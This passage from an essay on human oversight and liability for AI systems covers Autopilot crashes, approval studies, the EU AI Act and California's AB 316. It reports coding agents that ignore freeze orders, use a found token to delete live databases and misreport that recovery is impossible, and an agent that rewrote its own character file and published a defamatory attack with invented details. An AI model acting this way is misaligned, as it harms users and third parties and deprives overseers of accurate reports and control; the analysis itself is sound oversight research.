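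Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the car hit Herzberg. Fatigue of this kind does not account for her behaviour, because she had started the television show before she set off. But Bainbridge's argument helps to explain why the habit had not yet had consequences. Vasquez had completed that route 73 times with the software driving.

Looking at the road is not always enough either. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a very reliable automated car for about 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid. Some drivers received reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the reminders worked. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle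 while looking at it, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. Many of these drivers apparently kept expecting the car to act until it was too late. Drivers on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them crash, so the rate on a real road could well be lower.

### What updates add

A driver learns what to expect from a system by using it, but the maker can then replace the software. Vasquez's 73 trips would have been weak evidence of the system's safety even if the software had never changed. By the 3/n rule used earlier for Cursor's coding model, 73 trips without a dangerous failure would rule out only a failure rate above about 4% per trip. Most of those trips may also have been with older software. The car was running version 2018.071. If that number means the 71st day of 2018, the version dates from March 12, six days before the crash.

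An update can cause harm even if it improves the system. Let f be the number of failures per mile that the driver must catch, and m the share that the driver misses. The rate of accidents per mile is then

f × m.

An update that makes a car more reliable can still lead to more accidents if the driver becomes less attentive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 5% of the failures, causing one accident every 20,000 miles. An update then reduces failures to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 60% of them. There is now an accident about every 16,700 miles. The update reduces accidents only if the driver misses fewer than half of the remaining failures. According to research cited by the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

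An update can also change which situations a car handles badly. A driver who has learned that the car brakes in time for parked vehicles but late for cyclists will watch for cyclists, and a new version may instead brake late for parked vehicles. Release notes would help only if the maker knew about the change and the driver read them. There is no evidence that an update misled McGee, who was mistaken about Autopilot's basic capabilities.

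Florida law adds a difficulty for the victim of a bad update, because it requires the defect to have existed both at the time of the accident and while the product was in the manufacturer's possession. The Key Largo case met this requirement easily enough, since the car already had weak monitoring and allowed drivers to use Autopilot on unsuitable roads when Tesla sold it. If a fault arrives by download two years after the sale, a court would have to decide whether the relevant product is the car or the new software. Treating the software as the product seems more sensible, since the manufacturer had full control of the new version until releasing it.

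### Can better monitoring make supervision work?

Many engineers would say these drivers failed because nobody supervised them properly, and the Tempe evidence partly supports this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber occasionally checked camera footage and caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine of them. After the crash, it installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. That system would have detected Vasquez looking away for 26.5 seconds, more than 23 minutes before the crash, in time for a supervisor to end the trip.

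It might have helped less during the final glance. If the chime had sounded after three seconds, Vasquez would have looked up with about three seconds left. The NTSB estimated that she had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact. That would have given her roughly one second to recognise a woman in dark clothing and react, which is possible but tight.

Drivers can also learn to meet a monitoring system's requirements without paying attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within seconds, often by nudging the steering wheel, and learned to stop the warnings from escalating. The longer they used the system, the sooner they returned to other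 activities after a warning. The sample was small, but McGee's habit of shifting into Park and back was a cruder way of doing the same thing. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, but the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study show that it can still fail to detect when a driver is looking without preparing to act.

Locking out repeat offenders avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on regaining a distracted driver's attention in the last few seconds. Tesla later recalled its cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, found that the controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Cummings testified that the recall remedy would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because the car would probably have suspended McGee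 from Autopilot by then. The regulator has since counted 20 crashes in recalled cars and opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Whether supervision improved can't be determined from that count without the miles driven before and after the recall.

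## Approving what a software agent does: deleted databases and the European oversight rule

A programmer can supervise a coding agent by approving its commands one at a time. When the agent proposes a command, such as deleting a file, the software holds it until the programmer agrees. In principle this is easier than supervising a car, because the agent waits for an answer. But it works only if the dangerous command triggers an approval request and the programmer understands what the command would do. Neither victim of the two best-known accidents with coding agents mentions receiving such a request.

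### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from a user's descriptions. More than 100 hours into the work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. SaaStr reports that his side had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to stop making changes. Those warnings were only text in the model's input, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent could reach live data because Replit used one database for both testing and real use, which Lemkin had not realised.

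The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback function that also reverses database changes. The rollback worked, according to Lemkin's posts in LatestLY. Replit's chief executive promised him a refund, NDTV reported, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

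The second accident took nine seconds. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes booking software for some car rental companies. On Friday, April 24, 2026, he was using Cursor's editor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of a system that programmers use for testing. It hit a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

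Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower token. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one project or environment but concedes that the company didn't make this option obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane presumably needed to manage domains on the live system, and a token limited to that system might still have allowed the deletion, because these limits control where a token works, not what it can do there.

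An approval request might not have saved the database. The command contained a web address, the token and an instruction to delete a volume identified by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that the volume was live. A cautious reader might have stopped at the word "delete", but someone who thought the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the command because a language model produced it on request after the event.

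Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the company still could not tell him more than 30 hours later whether it could recover the data. On Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories and emails. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway restored everything on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. The backups had survived, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. In both accidents, the owner had good reason to think the data was gone when it could still be recovered.

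The rental companies bore much of the PocketOS loss, although they had chosen neither the agent nor the host. They would have trouble suing the provider of either for negligence, because English and American courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses between parties with no contract. Customers with a contract may not recover much either. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months' fees, with exceptions. Where the cap applies, a customer paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400. Replit's refund depended on its chief executive's goodwill.

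Neither account suggests that the agent had learned anything from its user. Its permissions were too broad from the start. In many other cases, permissions also widen over time because users get tired of approving the agent's actions.

### How people supervise agents in use

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

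Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing context or a correction in 32% and stopped an agent that was slow or stuck in 17%. If those shares hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed correcting. Watching is also easier when turns are short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long.

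Users were approving 97% of permission requests by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. These settings change the system's safety after release even though the model stays the same, and a later user of the same computer may not know about them.

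People who approve 97% of requests may be paying full attention, because 97% of the requests may be harmless. To find out, someone has to send them a request they should refuse.

### Whether people catch the errors

Anthropic tested how well people review a software agent's requests for approval, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI system automatically reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

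Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people working on real projects would probably do better. But low stakes do not explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. The decline looks more like the fading attention Bainbridge described, unless the testers who got through 50 requests were also the ones who clicked fastest.

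The testers would have added little to the automatic check. It missed 116 commands, and they caught six of them. If their refusals had been independent of the automatic check's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6% of 116), so the commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Using both would have cut the share missed from 11.0% to 10.4%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checking is better than constant approval but points out that it still lets through 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

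Unlike a dangerous command, which can look dangerous, finished work may contain a fault with no outward sign, like the insecure login page in the earlier Composer example. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the test but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told everyone that the test covered only basic functions. People fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

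Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Seeing the agent fail may have helped briefly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that result holds up in a larger study, people supervising a reliable agent may be especially likely to miss hidden faults, since nearly every task follows a correct one.

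Better displays could help people check an agent's work faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser. In one trial the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant believed the log. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. They reported the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These figures are rough because the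 study had only 12 participants, but it is worrying if a safety measure makes people more confident when they are wrong.

Older research on people working with AI suggests the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this disadvantage disappeared when the analysis covered only 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which automatically adds new studies as they appear, again found that the combination does better than people alone and worse than the better of the two. These results are averages over many kinds of task, whereas an overseer's main job is to prevent a rare disaster,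 so an overseer who makes the average result slightly worse could still be worth having.

### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal requirement. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A general coding agent is not normally high-risk, so the article would probably not have covered either deletion. Where it applies, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the deployer must assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must have five abilities:

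| The overseer must be able to | If the agent acts faster than a person reads | If the system has changed since the person's training |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Can still understand it, but can monitor only samples and alarms | Knows the limits of the old version and may not recognise an anomaly in the new one |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Yes, but awareness does not provide time to check | Yes, but may extend the trust the old version earned to the new one |
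| Interpret its output correctly | Only the output there is time to read | Only if the developer has updated the explanations |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can refuse to use it beforehand; can reverse afterwards only what is reversible | Yes, but past experience is a poor guide to when |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar, so that it halts safely | Can stop only the actions still to come | Yes, if the new version still halts safely |

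Being able to reverse an action matters most when the agent is fast. If an agent rejects 500 job applicants overnight, a recruiter who finds a mistake in the morning can reopen the applications if the post is still unfilled. A stop button would not have helped Crane, because the deletion took only nine seconds, but a delay before Railway erased anything would have. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay, but the older interface that the agent used had none until Railway added one that week. The overseer's ability to reverse a decision therefore depends heavily on how other companies have built the systems that the agent acts on, and Article 14 places no duties on those companies.

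Changing a system after release does the most harm to the overseer's understanding of it. A developer that updates its model twice a year can send overseers new instructions each time. But a developer that updates it every few hours, as Cursor did with Composer, could realistically tell them only about changes that affect what they should look for, and it would have to know which changes those are.

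The second ability, awareness of over-reliance, may be the least useful in practice. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had heard that the test was incomplete and still mostly relied on it. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, they went from catching 28% of hidden faults to 51%. Practice may explain part of this, but the improvement suggests that showing people what they have missed works better than a general warning. The effort of making a correction also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated, and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Developers who want oversight to work should therefore make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it.

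Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission originally proposed start dates no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The missing standards matter particularly for Article 14, because "effectively" is vague and the article does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

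### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green, who studies the public sector's use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 policies and found that they generally let a government use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. But research suggests that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Green argues that the requirement then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets officials avoid asking whether to use it at all. When something goes wrong, the overseer also takes blame that belongs to those who chose the algorithm, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

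Green wrote about tools that advise officials, such as risk scores for defendants, but his argument applies at least as well to agents. Those officials could concentrate on one decision at a time, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal of their own while also granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging safety and foreseeing consequences.

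A weak check may still be better than none, because refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands prevents some damage. A rule requiring one does harm only if it replaces something better or encourages people to run systems they would otherwise have avoided. Both seem possible here. Claude Code relied on manual approval by default until August 2026, although the automatic check did much better in Anthropic's tests, and Crane told ABC News that he had thought he was protected.

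A more constructive reply is that oversight works when people check a few important things, with enough time and knowledge, rather than everything. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and its overseer has half an hour, checking them all allows 1.8 seconds each. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, the overseer could check just the eight irreversible actions and spend nearly four minutes on each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms moving in this direction by letting people review plans before the agent carries them out and by flagging irreversible actions. Article 14 itself requires this kind of check when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must normally confirm the match before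 anyone acts on it.

The evidence for selective oversight is encouraging but thin. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they think harder about plans. But they may be rejecting plans they merely dislike, and none of the experiments covered here measured how many dangerous plans people catch. Selective oversight also depends on choosing the right cases for people to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at indicating which cases were doubtful.

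PocketOS shows how selection can go wrong. If the agent had been responsible for flagging irreversible actions, it might not have flagged the deletion, since by its own account it had mistaken the volume for a test copy. Railway knew which volume was in live use and whether a deletion could be undone, so it was better placed to require confirmation. Crane also concludes that the host should enforce the limit, because a model may not follow its instructions. A limit enforced by the host also stays in place when the model is changed.

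Green's demand for evidence is also fairly easy to meet. A deployer can test its overseers as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them dangerous requests that will never run and counting how many they refuse. It would have to repeat the test after each major update. The result would matter to an insurer and in a negligence case. A company that knew its staff caught only one dangerous command in seven could hardly argue that their approval was a reasonable precaution for a live database.

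## An agent that rewrites its own instructions, and California's bar on blaming the AI

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Nobody approved the attack beforehand, apparently because the agent's operator did not want to be asked. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent could also rewrite the file that described its personality. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, collects most of the public evidence.

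The agent had offered matplotlib a small speed improvement. Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires a human who understands each contribution, and because he had reserved the task for newcomers. The agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). According to Shambaugh, the agent attributed the rejection to ego and fear of competition, used personal information it had found online, and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

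### What the operator set and what the agent could change

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use tools and online accounts from a person's computer. The operator, who came forward anonymously after the attack, told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog often. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

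The agent's character came from SOUL.md, a text file that it read at the start of each session. It kept no memory between sessions except what was in this file and others like it. According to the file, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions and not let humans or AI bully it. The only firm rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information.

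Both the operator and the agent could edit this file. Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw's standard version contains the line "This file is yours to evolve." The operator's file also contained an instruction to tell the user about any change, but, as with Lemkin's warnings to Replit's agent, nothing enforced it.

It is unclear who wrote the most combative lines. The misspelt "Your a scientific programming God!" looks human, while other lines read more like AI writing. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file. They suspected that the file had gradually changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Programmers routinely keep every past version of their code, and doing the same for this file would have shown when the lines were added, with almost no extra effort.

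The operator says they did not read the attack before it appeared. They had asked for the blog so that they could read about the agent's work instead of receiving messages. They therefore monitored the agent mainly by reading what it had already published. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied "you should act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack.

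Not everyone believes this account. GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, recorded activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. Shambaugh says the attack came eight hours in. The regular activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it an order at any time. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was only pretending to be an agent at 5%.

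### What Shambaugh could claim from the operator

Defamation is the obvious claim, because the attack harmed Shambaugh's reputation. In America he would have to show that someone was at fault in publishing a false statement of fact about him. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person has generally had to prove at least negligence about whether the statement was true. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Shambaugh's work is widely used, but he was hardly famous before the attack, so he would probably need to prove only negligence.

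Much of the post would be safe from a lawsuit. Shambaugh had rejected the code partly because an AI agent submitted it, so calling the rejection discrimination is an opinion about something that happened. The post's speculation that he felt insecure is probably opinion too. Any claim he brought would have to rest on the post's invented details.

The operator's carelessness would be fairly easy to show. Reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes, which costs $5 if the operator's time is worth $60 an hour. If a false attack does $10,000 of damage, then under Learned Hand's formula, skipping the reading is negligent once the chance of such an attack exceeds one in 2,000 per post. These figures are invented, but language models often make up facts, and this one had instructions to be opinionated and to write about its dealings with real people.

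The operator's later conduct may matter as much. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a tavern owner could be liable for a defamatory message on a lavatory wall if he failed to remove it in a reasonable time after learning of it. An operator who knows what the agent has posted and leaves it on a site they control is in a similar position. This argument applies whether or not the operator ordered the attack, so Shambaugh would not need to prove which of his three explanations is right. He would still need to identify the operator, which he could try to do by suing an unnamed defendant and asking a court to order companies to hand over account records.

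Vicarious liability would be less useful, since it does not cover wrongs by software. If it did, the operator could escape liability by showing that the attack was a "frolic", when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, but that would be hard to argue. The operator had told the agent to blog and to answer comments however it liked, and it did both. Unlike an employee, the agent also had no private life to pursue instead. A press officer with the same instructions who libelled a critic would probably still be acting within the job.

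### The software's maker and the model's developer

If Shambaugh sued OpenClaw's makers, he would argue that they designed an agent that could publish, and rewrite its own character, without anyone's consent. To call this a product defect, he would first have to establish that the software is a product. The European Union's new liability law lists software as a product, but American courts decide case by case.

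The best-known American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Under that approach, the lack of an approval step in OpenClaw could be a product defect, but the insults could not.

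No higher court reviewed the ruling. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the parties, including Google as a defendant, agreed to settle in January and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes an agreement "in principle" covering several similar suits. Conway's reasoning may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

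Shambaugh would face two further obstacles. American product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property, not reputation, and strict liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, which may not include volunteers who give software away. Someone whom the agent had physically injured would have a stronger claim on the type of harm, but the question about volunteers would remain. OpenClaw's makers could also argue that the operator had rewritten the file, though this argument is weaker than usual because their standard version invited changes.

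The company that developed the model would be even harder to hold liable. The operator used several models, and nobody has publicly identified the one that wrote the attack. Even if someone did, Shambaugh would have to show that the developer was at fault for words it never saw. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the claim. Readers of MJ Rathbun's blog had less protection, but the operator contributed more to that than the model's developer did.

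### What AB 316 takes away from defendants

California's AB 316 has applied since January 1, 2026, about six weeks before the attack. The law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

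Lawmakers were thinking of cases like Air Canada's. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant had ever succeeded with such an argument. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) calls the bill "largely preemptive".

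TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would risk imposing strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. This was a reasonable worry about the early text, which barred the autonomy defence without listing the defences that remained. In September 2025 the Senate added the clause that preserves the other defences. A claimant must still prove every element of the case. The Assembly's analysis gives the example of navigation software that accelerates at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. She wins if she can show flaws in the software's design or testing, and its maker cannot argue in defence that the software "decided" to accelerate.

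The barred defence is harder to separate from the permitted ones than this example suggests. An operator who says "the agent did it on its own" and one who says "nobody could have foreseen what the agent did" may rely on the same logs. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill is meant to rule out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the statute expressly allows evidence of foreseeability. Courts will presumably follow the statute. The sensible reading is that an agent's independence does not excuse anyone by itself, but may help to show what a careful person would have expected.

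If a California court decided Shambaugh's case under its own state's law, the likely arguments would fare as follows:

| Argument | Does AB 316 allow it? | Prospects here |
|---|---|---|
| The operator blames the agent's own choice | No | None |
| The operator could not have foreseen an attack | Yes | Poor: they encouraged strong opinions and reviewed nothing |
| Someone on Moltbook influenced the file | Yes, as evidence of another person's fault | Poor: the operator made the connection and did not check the file |
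| OpenClaw's makers blame the operator's settings and neglect | Yes | Good, though their standard file invited self-editing |
| A model's developer says another company's model wrote the post | Yes | Good unless the operator's records show otherwise |

Only the general type of harm has to be foreseeable, and a false post about a named person is an ordinary risk of automated blogging. The operator's best argument against foreseeability is that Shambaugh himself calls the attack the first of its kind. That argument would be even weaker for the operator of a similar agent today, because the case received so much publicity.

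AB 316 would therefore change little for Shambaugh. It would spare him an argument he would probably have won, but it would not identify the operator, make OpenClaw a product, or help with claims that require a guilty state of mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) raises but does not answer the question of how defamation, fraud or discrimination claims that require intent would work when an AI system is the source of the harm. If Shambaugh counted as a public figure, the operator could truthfully say that they had not known the post was false because they had not read it. AB 316 would not bar this defence, because the operator would be denying something Shambaugh has to prove. He could reply that deliberately avoiding the truth is a form of recklessness, but an operator who was merely lazy might escape liability.

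### Yao: who planned the harmful step?

AB 316 prevents people from blaming the AI but does not divide the blame among them. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes dividing it by examining how the person and the agent planned the harmful step. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis of shared action in terms of plans that fit together. Yao claims only that AI agents imitate shared planning well enough for courts to borrow rules about people who work together, not that the agents truly share plans with people.

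When a person controls each step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product law applies. When a person follows an AI system's advice, such as a lawyer who files cases invented by ChatGPT, the rules on professional negligence and misleading advice apply. When a person sets a goal and the agent chooses the method, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, such as a builder who is asked for a wall and decides how to build it. The client is usually not liable for the builder's carelessness. When an agent substitutes a goal that nobody gave it, Yao treats this as a frolic. The user is not liable for the agent's conduct, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed it.

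In Yao's main example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

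A court using Yao's method would take the agent's log and put four questions to the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal? Heyneman did: access to Davos.
2. Does a chain of smaller goals and actions connect that goal to the step? It does, because sponsorship was a way of getting in.
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions? That depends on what Heyneman had allowed it to agree to.
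4. Did the agent cross a high-risk line, such as a large financial commitment, without asking? It did.

The sponsorship was therefore an unauthorised means to an existing goal. Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable if the agent could commit its user without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, and would reduce Heyneman's claim if he had knowingly given it unlimited authority. This result seems fair, but it would be harder to reach in practice because, as in the PocketOS case, Heyneman lost only money and his contract may limit what the provider owes.

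MJ Rathbun is harder to classify. Yao thinks the agent moved towards a new goal when it wrote the attack. But according to Shambaugh, the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, and getting code accepted was its job. On that reading, the attack counts under Yao's second question as another bad method, like the sponsorship. The classification matters because the developer is strictly liable only if the agent changed its goal. GitHub's records show what the agent did, but not the intermediate steps that might show which reading is right.

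The contractor comparison has a deeper problem. The law can spare a client who doesn't supervise a builder because the victim can sue the builder, who has money or insurance. Nobody can sue MJ Rathbun, so if the operator is also spared, the victim can only turn to the people who made the software, and volunteers may have neither money nor a legal duty to pay. The rule would also favour operators who don't supervise their agents, since the less they direct an agent, the more it resembles a contractor. Yao partly answers this objection by counting it against operators when they knowingly grant autonomy or ignore warnings. But those are reasons to use ordinary negligence, which covers this operator without the comparison. In California, an operator who argued that the agent was on a frolic would also come very close to the defence that AB316 forbids.

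Yao's design proposals are more convincing than the sorting. Yao says agents should ask for confirmation before high-risk steps, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A confirmation request might not have stopped the attack, given how this operator answered messages and how rarely Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, but it would have left a record of whether the operator approved the post. Yao would also let courts draw inferences against whoever controlled a missing log. That works against an identifiable company, but it doesn't help a claimant who hasn't yet found the operator.

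### Arbel and colleagues: which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the problem of identification. It describes a future household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and breaks into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which one authorised the break-in.

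They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each AI action to a responsible human, a link Shambaugh lacked, from "thick" identification, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals so that the law can reward or punish it directly. They want thick identification because people cannot watch everything their agents do. If a fine would set back an agent's goals, a competent agent should avoid the conduct that leads to it, whether or not it is conscious.

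MJ Rathbun shows how hard thick identification is. It ran on several models at different times, and its personality file changed without its operator noticing. Banning its GitHub account would not prevent someone from loading the same file under another name, and withdrawing one of the models would affect thousands of unrelated users.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. Every official act would carry a digital certificate that identified the company and, through it, the owners. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so the agents in charge would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control with the wrong agents would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single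 agents with steady goals and to take care not to lose money in court.

The certificate would have helped in Davos, because the organisers could have refused to negotiate without one and checked what the agent had authority to sign. It would have helped Shambaugh less, because an uncertified agent's blog post can do damage without the legal recognition that a contract needs to take effect. To prevent that, sites such as GitHub would have to turn away agents without certificates. Shambaugh wants something similar, with rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce them.

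Punishing the agent itself has a more serious weakness: an A-corp cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a harmful shortcut would cause damage L, the A-corp has assets A, and the chance that a court makes it pay is p. Its expected loss from taking the shortcut is

p × (the smaller of A and L).

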